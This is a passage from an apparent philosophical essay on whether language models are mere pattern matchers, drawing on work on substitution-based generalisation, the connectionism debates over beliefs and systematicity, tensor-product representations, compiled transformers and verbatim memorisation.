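This seems right about the loose use of the phrase, and it resembles Millière and Buckner's warning against inferring what a model does from what it was trained on. It is less fair to people who say which algorithm they mean. For example, Studdiford and Lupyan claim that certain parts of a model respond more to content than to form and that these parts drive its human-like answers. Experiments could refute this claim about the model's algorithm.

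Distributed storage may well matter to how a model reasons, even if it seems to belong to Marr's implementation level. Marr's algorithmic level includes representations, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Storage can also limit which algorithms are available, as it did in the small linear memory, where the outputs for two keys fixed the output for a third. But the facts about storage don't identify a single algorithm or rule out a description in terms of rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbolic explanations can remain useful at the computational level even if the underlying algorithm isn't symbolic.

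### Pattern matching as substitution

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition. It develops the idea of swapping fragments that behave alike in a way that lets researchers predict, before any test, which new inputs a pattern matcher can handle.

Take a task in which every input is a sequence of tokens of fixed length and a function f gives the correct output. Let D be the set of inputs that the learner has observed. Choose some of the positions in the sequence, and consider two fragments that could fill them. The fragments are functionally k-equivalent in D if they meet two conditions:

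1. D contains at least k pairs of inputs that have one fragment or the other in the chosen positions and are identical everywhere else.
2. In every such pair, both inputs have the same output.

The number k is how much evidence the learner needs to establish an equivalence. With k = 1, one shared context is enough. A single contradictory pair rules out the equivalence, however many other pairs agree.

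The substitution graph has a point for every possible input. A line joins two inputs if swapping k-equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The k-coverage of D is the set of inputs connected by a path of lines to an observed input. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation by such swaps, so by definition pattern matching cannot extend beyond the k-coverage.

Here is a case small enough to check by hand. The task has two steps, or hops:

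f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The function f₁ turns the first two tokens into an intermediate state, and f₂ combines that state with the third token. The learner sees neither function, only these four examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| A B 1 | red |
| C D 1 | red |
| A B 2 | blue |
| E F 3 | green |

The function f₁ maps AB, CD and EF to the same internal state, s. The function f₂ then maps s with 1 to red, s with 2 to blue and s with 3 to green.

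Suppose the learner is tested on C D 2. AB and CD share one context, a following 1, and both gave red there, so they are 1-equivalent. Replacing CD with AB turns the test input into A B 2, which the learner has seen, so the answer is blue and C D 2 is inside 1-coverage.

The correct answer for E F 2 is also blue, but this input is outside coverage. EF has appeared only before a 3, where neither AB nor CD has appeared, so nothing in the data shows that EF behaves like them. Adding one example, E F 1 with the output red, would bring E F 2 within coverage.

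Researchers would ordinarily class E F 2 as within the training domain, because both of its steps occur in the examples and only the combination is new. Coverage is stricter because it also requires a link to an input whose output is known. A B 3 and C D 3 are linked to each other, so the learner could infer that they have the same output, but neither is linked, even indirectly, to an observed input, so it couldn't infer what that output is. If the learner requires two shared contexts instead of one, AB and CD no longer count as equivalent, and even C D 2 is no longer covered.

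### What the trained models did

Chang and colleagues tested this by training transformers of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design from random starting weights. In the main experiment, the task had two hops and 50 tokens, and the training set contained 10,000 examples. They assigned the outputs of f₁ and f₂ at random, which removed regularities, such as a + b = b + a, that a model could have exploited. They also left 30% of each function's possible inputs out of training. One test set combined steps from training in new ways, and the other contained inputs with at least one step that never occurred in training.

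On the new combinations, accuracy rose with the number of contexts supporting the necessary swap. The model learned the well-supported inputs early, but those with little support still lagged after very long training. Even a training set half the size would have put all these inputs inside 1-coverage, so one shared context, though enough in principle, was not enough in practice. Chang and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models do badly on rare combinations of familiar things.

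Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate expected from guessing among 50 tokens, no matter how long training continued. The design guaranteed this result, so it isn't evidence against transformers. The function was filled in at random, so even someone who understood the task perfectly could only guess a hidden entry. The result confirms that the test had no shortcuts, but the informative finding is how accuracy varied inside coverage.

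Would a bigger model need less evidence? Chang and colleagues proved that, for a two-hop task with n tokens, a learner confined to k-coverage needs roughly nᶜ examples to handle every new combination, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

So c is 2 if one shared context is enough, 2.25 if the learner needs two, and close to 2.5 if it needs many. They then measured how much data the models needed as the number of tokens grew. The exponent was 2.13 for a model with 68 million weights, 2.26 for one with 96 million and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. At 2.26, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by almost five. Mamba, which isn't a transformer, also gave an exponent within the predicted range.

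Increasing model size therefore did not help on the two-hop task. On a related task with four input tokens, the exponent did fall, from 2.47 in the smallest model to 2.17 in the largest, but the three-hop exponents stayed between 2.5 and 2.61. Even the largest model had only 1.5 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

### When one variable acts through two paths

In a variant of the task, the second token affects the output both through f₁ and as a direct input to f₂. AB and CD still lead to the same intermediate state, but f₂ now also receives B in one case and D in the other, so A B 1 and C D 1 can have different answers. Only pairs that end in the same token, such as AB and GB, remain safe to swap.

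A learner that works by substitution should therefore form a separate version of the state for each value of the second token, and the models did this. They failed to generalise fully even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations. The model with 1.5 billion weights did no better, and Mamba showed the same trend. Training for 36,000 passes through the data eventually raised accuracy to 0.96, but the activations still showed no single pattern for the intermediate state. They grouped by the state and the second token together, which makes the representation of the state fractured in the sense used in the previous section.

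Chang and colleagues also trained models to write down the intermediate state before the final answer, a simple form of chain of thought. On the three-hop task, this cut the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76 because each hop became a separate, easier prediction. This method helped only partly when a variable acted through two paths, and the activations for the state still depended on the second token.

### Other ways to generalise

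By this definition, anything that works outside coverage isn't pattern matching. Chang and colleagues name two other kinds of generalisation that can work there, but don't claim the list is complete.

Property-based generalisation uses a fact about a function that holds for all its inputs. If a learner has grasped that order doesn't affect a sum, it can answer 5 + 3 after seeing only 3 + 5, without evidence about which fragments behave alike. Another such property is that one input never affects the output.

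Shared-operator generalisation uses the same operation in more than one place. For example, to find someone's maternal grandmother, you look up a mother twice. A learner that uses one "mother of" operation for both steps can apply a fact it learned in the first step to the second. In Chang and colleagues' tasks, f₁ and f₂ were different functions, so this kind of generalisation was impossible.

They say their framework predicts the reversal curse, the failure to reverse a learned fact, because a statement in one direction contains no evidence of equivalence for the other. If they are right, the small transformers that Wang and Sun trained to reverse facts were probably doing more than pattern matching in this sense.

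Under this definition, success outside coverage shows that a system is doing more than pattern matching. But success inside coverage is only weak evidence that a system is just matching patterns, because one that follows a general rule will also get C D 2 right. For an ordinary language model, nobody yet knows where coverage ends. The published method for computing it handles sequences of one fixed length, and Chang and colleagues leave natural text and variable lengths to future work. Real language also mixes all three kinds of generalisation, so we can rarely tell which of them produced a chatbot's correct answer.

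### What follows about storage

Coverage depends only on the data, so two learners with the same training set have the same k-coverage, however they are built. The definition of pattern matching adds only that the learner generalises by swapping equivalent fragments. It doesn't specify how the learner stores the fragments or the examples.

This is a problem for premise 3. A program could keep each training example in its own database row, work out which fragments are equivalent, and answer new questions by substitution. It would be a pure pattern matcher in Chang and colleagues' sense, even though its storage wouldn't be distributed. And if a network with thoroughly distributed weights learned that order makes no difference to a sum and applied this to numbers it had never seen added, it would be doing something other than pattern matching. So shared weights are neither necessary nor sufficient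 for being a pattern matcher in this sense.

The other senses don't support the premise either. Reliance on co-occurrence and sensitivity to content both concern which features of a prompt affect the answer. Retrieval does involve storage, but its clearest example, Block's conversation machine, stores every exchange separately. Marcus would reply that a network can also store texts in pieces and reassemble them. That is possible, but it makes distributed storage at best compatible with retrieval, not evidence for it.

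The way a model stores things may still predict how it will generalise, and the same experiments offer some evidence for this. Chang and colleagues compared the activations for inputs that share an intermediate state with the activations for inputs that don't. In the ordinary two-hop task, inputs with the same intermediate state formed tight clusters, which were tighter where more contexts supported the swap. Inputs outside coverage formed no clusters. Interventions on the activations indicated that the clusters helped to produce the answers. An engineer without access to the training data might therefore use the clusters to predict which new inputs the model would get right.

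The forecast would depend on whether inputs with the same state received similar patterns of activity, not on whether the representation was distributed. Each pattern was a vector of 768 numbers, and no single number had to stand for the state. A model could use the same distributed pattern for the state every time, which would be a good sign, or a different one in each context, which would be a bad sign. Both are equally distributed, so Premise 1 doesn't distinguish between them.

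A model with a split state can still be accurate, as the one that reached 0.96 without forming a single state was. The split made the task harder to learn, since the model needed nearly all the possible combinations and an enormous amount of training, but researchers couldn't have learned this from its final test score. Researchers can also overlook a state that the model does represent consistently. Some standard tools, such as the logit lens, translate activations in the middle of a model into words from its vocabulary. The clusters in these experiments did not always line up with the vocabulary, so a researcher using such a tool could easily have concluded that the model had no intermediate state.

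## Whether distributed storage rules out beliefs and structured thought

Premise 2 is that a system with distributed, entangled knowledge has no separate beliefs, rules or models of the world. Philosophers debated a very similar claim around 1990, after some psychologists proposed that the human mind works like a neural network, a view called connectionism. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if a certain kind of connectionism is right about human memory, people have no beliefs. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that human thought has a structure that connectionism cannot explain.

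### What common sense takes a belief to be

Ramsey and colleagues start from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They say that anyone who does this assumes three things about beliefs, which together they call propositional modularity:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
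- Beliefs are semantically interpretable. Each has a content, and general truths about people refer to that content. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
- Beliefs play a causal role. Each can produce other beliefs and behaviour, and can also sit idle.

To illustrate the causal role, they imagine that Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which beliefs he used.

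Older psychological models of memory fit this picture easily. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A psychologist can delete one node without changing the others, and can check which nodes a particular search activated.

### Two networks trained on animal facts

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, Network A, and trained it to judge whether 16 sentences were true. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have fins". They encoded each sentence as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, giving 68 weights, plus five biases. They stopped training when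 the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

The trained network also classified two new sentences correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". A pattern matcher in Chang and colleagues' sense could have done the same. The training sentences pair both dogs and cats with fur, paws, fleas and fins, and the answers are the same for both animals. Replacing "cats" with "dogs" turns each new sentence into a training sentence.

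Network B had the same design and was trained on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra fact would be an extra node. But the weights of the two networks differed in many places, and nobody could point to the part of Network B that held the fact about eggs. Ramsey and colleagues argued that it made no sense to ask whether that fact had played a role in a given judgement.

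We ordinarily assume that everyone who believes that dogs have fur is alike in a way that matters to psychology. Networks A and B both contain this information, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but the paper also claims that these networks share no feature that a connectionist theory could use in its laws. The paper shows the weights but reports no systematic search for shared structure.

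### From missing parts to missing beliefs

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. The network has no discrete, identifiable parts that represent individual propositions.
2. So the representation of a single proposition cannot play a causal role in what the network computes.
3. Folk psychology implies that single beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
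4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that human memory works like Network A, only that their conclusion follows if it does. Critics pointed out, for example, that Henry can learn where the keys are from one remark, whereas the network needs extensive retraining to learn one sentence. Ramsey and colleagues replied that this objection, if correct, would show only that the "if" part of their claim was false. They also limited the claim to networks offered as theories of thought itself, excluding those meant to show how a brain might carry out thinking that psychologists describe in other terms.

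A network might store its propositions separately in a way that nobody has noticed, which would make step 1 false. A word processor can scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence and leave the rest. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a hidden code in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that one was likely. Researchers now have better ways to look for one. Wu and colleagues, for example, isolated two yes-or-no variables in Alpaca that an inspection of single neurons would miss. But those variables described a price in the current prompt, and a belief has to last beyond the prompt.

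Another suggestion was to look for beliefs in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other sentences produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these patterns don't last long enough to be beliefs. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although you rarely think about it, while the network produces a pattern only when it receives the matching sentence. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like identifying the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. That disposition lasts when the pattern is absent, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. But in Clouseau's case, one disposition would have to be active while another was idle, and Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to make that distinction when the same weights underlie both.

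The two suggestions work better together. Egan sees no reason why one account must cover both the beliefs a person has had for years and the ones active now. Long-standing beliefs may depend on the weights, and active ones on the current activations. She points out that symbolic theories also need two accounts, because people have too many long-standing beliefs to store each in its own data structure. Network A makes this combination look less promising than it is, because it evaluates one sentence at a time and draws no inferences from one fact to another, so nothing in it corresponds to Clouseau's inference. A transformer computes activations for every token in its prompt, and information about the hotel could affect its answer on one occasion and not on another.

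### Whether a cause needs a part of its own

Step 2 assumes that a state must be a separate part of the network to have effects of its own. Egan objects that Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for this. Items that are discrete in one science often correspond to nothing discrete in the science below it. In her example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia has a distinct effect in genetics, but the complex of chemical structures that makes it up may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. She also doubts that beliefs are quite as separate as Henry's case suggests, since if he forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something.

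Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, argue against the same step. They take it to rest on the idea that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation those units and connections encode must be active too. They claim to have a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single distributed representation.

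A linear memory like the one worked through earlier also gives a counterexample, and it needs only four weights. It stores two facts, with keys k₁ = (1, 1) and k₂ = (1, −1) and values v₁ = (2, 1) and v₂ = (1, 3):

W = ½(v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ)

The rows of W are (1.5, 0.5) and (2, −1). Multiplying W by k₁ gives (2, 1), and multiplying it by k₂ gives (1, 3), so both facts are recovered exactly. Every weight combines contributions from both facts. Subtracting ½v₂k₂ᵀ from W changes all four weights, leaving the rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the new matrix by k₁ still gives (2, 1), but multiplying it by k₂ now gives (0, 0). The subtraction has removed the second fact without affecting the first, much as in Henry's nap.

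The memory also separates active facts from idle ones. When the input is k₁, the second fact adds ½v₂(k₂·k₁) to the output. This term is zero because the keys are at right angles, so the second fact doesn't affect the answer, even though every weight that stores it is in use.

One objection is that the storage here isn't really distributed, because each fact has its own direction. If so, distribution over weights doesn't imply a lack of discrete states, and the evidence for premise 1 is mostly about weights and neurons. A better objection is that language models store so many facts that their keys overlap. Deleting one fact then disturbs others, and facts not in use affect the output. Discreteness is therefore a matter of degree, to be measured in each model.

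Andy Clark proposed a way to identify active beliefs without finding a separate part for each. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark held that a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. If I see a car crash and phone for an ambulance, my belief about the crash meets this condition, but my belief that cats have fur doesn't. Stich replies that the test fails when another belief could have led to the same result. Suppose Clouseau reasoned only from his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that his belief about the train played no part.

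In a network, experimenters can partly avoid this problem. They can record the activations while the model reaches its conclusion, then remove the information about the train while holding the activations for the hotel at their original values. If the conclusion disappears, the model had relied on the information about the train. This works only where researchers can tell the two sets of activations apart, and even then it shows only what happened on one occasion. But it gives a clear meaning to a question that Ramsey and colleagues thought senseless for networks like theirs.

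### Beliefs as dispositions

Step 3 depends on what beliefs are. On a dispositional account, to believe that the hotel is closed is to be ready to act and reason accordingly, for example by not trying to book a room there, sending a friend somewhere else, or doubting the butler. The philosopher Daniel Dennett often seems to endorse a view like this. Stich notes that if Dennett is right, no discovery about a creature's inner mechanism could show that it lacks beliefs, as long as it behaves appropriately.

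Premise 2 would then be false, since distributed storage couldn't rule out beliefs. A language model would still need consistent dispositions to count as having them. If it says a hotel is closed when asked directly, but recommends the hotel to a traveller a moment later, its dispositions are too inconsistent to make a clear case of belief. Researchers test for similar consistency when they implant facts in models and measure how deeply those facts are embedded. A problem for the dispositional view is that a purely behavioural version of it seems to imply that Block's conversation machine has beliefs, since the machine behaves as a believer would in conversation, even though it looks up every reply.

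Egan avoids this by keeping beliefs as inner causes of behaviour. She denies only that common sense has any view about how the brain, or a network, realises them. Clark also requires a believer to grasp the concepts involved and have a conscious mental life. A language model might not meet these requirements, but distributed storage wouldn't be the reason.

Even if all four steps succeed and folk psychology is false, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but astronomers concluded that he had misdescribed them, not that planets don't exist. Chemists did conclude that there was no phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things. Ramsey and colleagues argued that beliefs would be rejected as phlogiston was, because nothing in the new theory would resemble them closely enough, though they called such decisions a judgement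 call. Stich later withdrew his support for this step. He came to suspect that no correct theory of reference settles such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" may therefore be neither true nor false.

### What tacit knowledge adds

Budding's conditions for tacit knowledge are weaker than those for belief. Behaviour that fits a rule is not enough, since a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils do. The behaviour must also have the common cause that Davies required, which he called causal systematicity, and the inputs must be similar enough to engage it. Finally, the inputs and outputs must represent something, as questions about the Eiffel Tower and the answer "Paris" do.

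In the editing experiments that Budding cites, perfect systematicity would mean that every edit carried over to rewordings and left other facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues' edits scored high on both measures, but below 100%. Budding suggests that some edits may have missed the mechanism, or that the mechanisms may overlap or extend over several layers.

Tacit knowledge in this sense doesn't have to be stored separately, but it isn't obviously belief. A speaker can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without the concepts to state it, and may use it only to form sentences. By contrast, Clouseau can use his belief about the train to catch a liar, plan a trip or explain an empty platform. Budding leaves open whether language models have anything stronger than tacit knowledge, but a model that met her conditions for tacitly knowing a fact would not be retrieving memorised answers about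 it one by one.

### Why thoughts come in families

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks contain representations but objected that these representations lack parts. They argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

A symbolic system explains this with almost no extra assumptions. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", which such a system might represent as I(a, b, c), with one symbol for introducing and one for each person. A system that can build this representation already has all the parts it needs to build I(b, a, c), "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". It can also replace the first name with "someone" to infer that someone introduced Bill to Claire, and the same step works whoever did the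 introducing.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that networks only associate. In their view, activity in some nodes raises or lowers activity in others through connections whose strength depends on training, and nothing operates on structured symbols. If the state for "John loves Mary" doesn't contain parts for John, Mary and loving, a network could have that state without having one for "Mary loves John". It could also learn to go from one whole thought to another without any step that applies to all thoughts of that form.

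They say in a note that whether a network codes something with one unit or many will usually matter little to their argument. A network with a separate unit for each complete thought would have no more structure than one that used patterns across many units. So even if they are right, their argument gives no reason to infer from distributed storage that a network lacks structure.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed for whether a speaker's thoughts have parts. Evans invented a language of ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker might know what each name and predicate means and how to combine them, while another might have memorised 100 separate meanings. They would behave alike on those 100 sentences. But if both learn a new sentence, Fz, which applies a familiar predicate,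 F, to a new name, z, only the first speaker would be able to understand Gz and Hz, which apply other familiar predicates to z.

### A sentence in four numbers

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with a way to give distributed vectors parts. His method uses one vector for each role in a sentence and another for each filler, the thing that occupies the role. To put a filler in a role, you multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives their tensor product. The sentence's vector is the sum of these products.

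Take a relation with two roles, the one who loves and the one who is the object of that love. Let the role vectors be a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1), and let John be j = (2, 1) and Mary m = (1, 3). "John loves Mary" is then

S = jaᵀ + mbᵀ

which has the rows (3, 1) and (4, −2). "Mary loves John" is maᵀ + jbᵀ, with the rows (3, −1) and (4, 2). If you simply added the vectors for the two names, both sentences would come out as (3, 4), and nobody could tell who loves whom. The tensor products keep that information, even though each number in S mixes John with Mary.

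Multiplying S by a and dividing by 2, the squared length of a, recovers who does the loving. The result is (4, 2)/2 = (2, 1), which is John. Multiplying by b instead gives (2, 6)/2 = (1, 3), which is Mary. Recovery is exact because the role vectors are at right angles. If they weren't, each result would contain some of the other filler, unless the read-out corrected for it.

Networks can also compute with such vectors. If the relation is "is married to", the two people can always change places. A network can swap them by reversing the signs in the second column, which turns (3, 1) and (4, −2) into (3, −1) and (4, 2). The same operation works for any two people, including ones the network has never seen together, because it depends only on the roles and not on the fillers. Fixed weights can therefore apply a general rule, in the sense of the previous section, to a distributed representation.

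The example shows only what is possible, because its role vectors were chosen by hand and training might not produce them. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky agreed that giving networks the systematicity that symbolic systems have by default takes considerable ingenuity. The paper *Systematicity* reports simulations in which two widely used kinds of network generalised less systematically than human subjects, while tensor networks overcame this limitation.

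### The charge of mere implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted from the start that engineers could build a symbolic system out of network parts. They argued that a network that handled "Mary loves John" because it had symbols for Mary, John and loving would implement their theory rather than rival it. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain the systematicity of thought, their theory is inadequate. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought (a system of inner symbols with grammatical structure), they have no alternative theory.

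Smolensky wanted to escape the dilemma with real structure that didn't simply copy the symbolic kind. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists his model among several proposed as meeting the challenge, and says it is generally unclear whether they did. One reason for doubt is that the word "John" is a separate part of a written sentence, whereas John's vector is mixed with Mary's in S and has to be calculated, so it isn't obvious that it counts as a constituent. But changing j in the example changes what the network reads out for the first role but not for the other, which is a large part of what we want from a constituent.

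Others attacked the dilemma itself. Russin and colleagues report Robert Hadley's point that a programmer could also write a symbolic system that isn't systematic, so symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a program would need extra, unmotivated rules to block the sentences it leaves out. David Chalmers noticed that the argument against networks relies on features that every network has, including networks that implement symbolic systems. If the argument worked, it would show that those networks can't be systematic either, which Fodor and Pylyshyn would not accept.

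Whether a network implements symbols or offers an alternative to them matters a great deal to a theory of the human mind, but much less here. If a language model implemented a symbolic system, it would have structured thought in exactly the sense that Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about, even though its knowledge would still be spread over weights. Their reply therefore counts against premise 2.

### The challenge in 2026

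Russin and colleagues think modern networks have plausibly overcome the first horn of the dilemma, the charge that networks can't behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree. They test one of the best-known pieces of evidence, a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni described in *Nature* in 2023. The model learned to interpret invented languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. For each new language, it received a few examples and a query in a single string, and had to answer without any change to its weights. Lake and Baroni called their best-performing version perfectly systematic.

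Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the same kind of language but varied the queries. Of 100 randomly generated queries, the model got 51 right under every pairing of words with colours, 24 under only some pairings, and 25 under none. One difficult query, with English words in place of the invented ones, was "red surround yellow after yellow thrice". The answer is three yellow discs, then red, yellow, red. The model gave this pattern 46% of the time across all pairings (70% if another possible reading of the phrase is accepted), although it succeeded on the very similar query in which all three colours are the same. It scored 62% when the colour it had seen only on its own was green, but 16% when that colour was yellow. A rule that ignores content should work equally well for both colours.

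The model also failed just outside its training range. It was trained on operations with outputs of two to eight discs, and could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new models without any operations of length four, the models could not reliably handle operations of that length.

These are serious failures, and this model seems to have relied on patterns from its training. But they don't support the paper's broader statement that networks with generic designs don't behave systematically, because the experiments cover only small models and one training method. The paper also has no human results on the new queries, although its authors strongly suspect that people would do better. It cites GPT-4's score of 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and several generations of stronger models have followed it.

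The paper's other argument would hold even if a model scored perfectly. Suppose a language had only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A machine could list all four and use them correctly, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four rather than just three. Goodale and Mascarenhas say that the original challenge was to explain this kind of completeness, and that behaviour alone can't meet that challenge.

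This seems right as a point about theories of the human mind, but it doesn't show that a particular trained network lacks structured representations. Even if a network's design doesn't guarantee that it will represent John and Mary as reusable parts, training may still produce that result. To find out, researchers have to examine the trained model, as they have done with networks that learned exact algorithms.

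### What each argument would establish

If Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument succeeds and applies to language models, then these models lack beliefs as common sense understands them. That would not show how the models get their answers, since a pocket calculator also lacks beliefs and still multiplies by a rule. So even if the argument succeeded completely, it would not support premise 3.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is closer to the charge that language models are pattern matchers. A system limited to associations between whole thoughts couldn't apply one operation to every sentence of a given form and would have to rely on resemblance to what it had already learned. But the argument applies only to networks whose representations lack usable parts, and the tensor products show that distributed representations can have such parts.

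A system can also have either lack without the other. Evans's speaker who memorised 100 sentences could forget one and keep the other 99, and each sentence could guide what the speaker says without the others playing a part. That is roughly what propositional modularity requires, but this speaker can't handle a new name. A network that uses tensor products can put a new name into either role once it has a vector for that name, although no number in its representation of a sentence represents one word alone.

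## Cases that separate how knowledge is stored from how it is used

The speaker who memorised 100 sentences and the network that uses tensor products suggest that how knowledge is stored can vary independently of how it is used. A stricter test is to look for a real example of every combination of storage and use.

Storage is localised here if each item, whether a fact or a step in a procedure, has its own place, and distributed if many items share the same weights. Use is rote if a system only reproduces answers or passages it has already received, and general if it applies a procedure to new inputs. If distributed storage implied rote use, no system could combine distributed storage with general use.

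| | Rote use | General use |
|---|---|---|
| Localised storage | A lookup table | A hand-written program, or a transformer compiled from one |
| Distributed storage | A passage that a language model has memorised word for word | A small transformer that has learned modular addition |

### A table and a program for the same sums

Addition modulo 7 works like a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6. Adding 5 and 4 gives 9, which is 2 on this clock. There are 49 possible sums, and a lookup table has a row for each. Changing the answer to 5 + 4 from 2 to 3 leaves the other 48 answers unchanged, so the table would pass any test of clean editing. But the table works purely by rote, so if only 15 rows are filled in, it gives no answer for the other 34 sums.

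A programmer could replace the table with one line of code that adds the two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 7. This rule works for every pair, but the answer to 5 + 4 is no longer stored separately. The programmer can't change that answer alone without adding an exception, and changing the 7 in the code to an 8 alters 21 of the 49 answers. These side effects occur because the program stores a rule, as a pocket calculator does, but someone who saw only the side effects might think it stored its facts badly.

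### A program inside a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, without any training. One of the programs sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, the compiled model counts how many others in the list are smaller. For 30, 10 and 20, the counts are two, zero and one. These counts determine each number's position in the sorted list, and an attention layer then moves the numbers there.

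The compiler gives each variable its own set of directions, orthogonal to the others, so an engineer can identify the directions that carry the target position. The compiled models are general only up to a fixed length and vocabulary. Some of their feed-forward layers are lookup tables, so a general procedure can have memorised parts, just as people multiplying large numbers on paper rely on a memorised times table.

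Lindner and colleagues then reduced the number of dimensions in compiled models by training a matrix to compress the activations while keeping all other weights frozen. A program that calculates what fraction of the letters in a string are "x" worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. When they compressed it to 8 dimensions, the most important variables mostly kept their own dimensions, while some others moved to overlapping directions.

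The compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the original's. It apparently represented the target position as a single number instead of giving each possible position its own dimension. So packing the variables more tightly changed some details of the computation but didn't make either model rote.

### Passages that models know by heart

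Language models sometimes reproduce long passages from their training data word for word. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied how they do this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They continued training two copies of each of several partly trained Pythia models. Both copies saw almost the same text, but one also saw new passages at fixed intervals. These came from a set of 100 texts, each 256 tokens long, published online after the original training data was collected. The other copy was used for comparison, to show what the model would have produced without the new passages.

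This comparison matters because a matching passage doesn't prove memorisation. A Stanford AI Lab article on the research describes a list of medical abbreviations that occurred once in the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The model could complete the list exactly, but so could an earlier version that hadn't yet seen it. In a direct test, the larger model could reproduce at most 12 tokens, on average, of a new passage it had seen once. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in a passage, the average fell to about 5.

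Models needed repetition to memorise longer stretches of text. Versions of a model from later in training memorised more, and most versions remembered ordinary text better than shuffled text. Rote memory therefore improved along with general skill at predicting language.

Huang and colleagues then looked for the activations that triggered memorised passages, such as the opening of the first Harry Potter book, in which the Dursleys are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". They replaced activations from the prompt, one at a time, with activations from unrelated text and checked whether the next word changed. The word "thank" depended partly on middle-layer activations at the name "Dursley", but "much" depended only on "very" and "thank", which the model had just produced. No single activation in the prompt triggered the whole passage. A prompt about "Mr and Mrs Weasley" of Privet Drive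 triggered the same continuation, so the exact wording wasn't necessary either.

In another experiment, on a model with 160 million weights, they transferred activations from the copy trained on the passages to the copy that wasn't. Activations from the last layer made the second copy produce the next memorised token 85% of the time, but no transfer at a single location reliably made it produce the next four tokens. In most layers, more than half of the effect on the next token remained when the second copy received only the input to a component and processed it with its own weights, which came entirely from general training. In a few early layers, much less of the effect remained, so those layers probably stored more of the memorised information.

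Reciting a memorised passage is a less pure example of rote use than a lookup table, because the model also uses general knowledge of grammar and of the characters. The copy without the passages could predict about a quarter of the memorised tokens anyway. Marcus's suggestion that models reconstruct texts from distributed pieces fits these findings well. But the models use many of the same components to write new sentences, so knowing that a passage is distributed isn't enough to determine whether the model is reciting it.

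Memorised passages can also be hard to remove. Huang and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on a small model, using both the original prompts and variations on them. With two of the methods, varying the prompts raised the share of passages that could still be recovered in full from 22% to 56%. The difficulty of deleting or editing knowledge therefore doesn't show whether a model uses it by rote or by following a rule.

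### How a network learned to add on a circle

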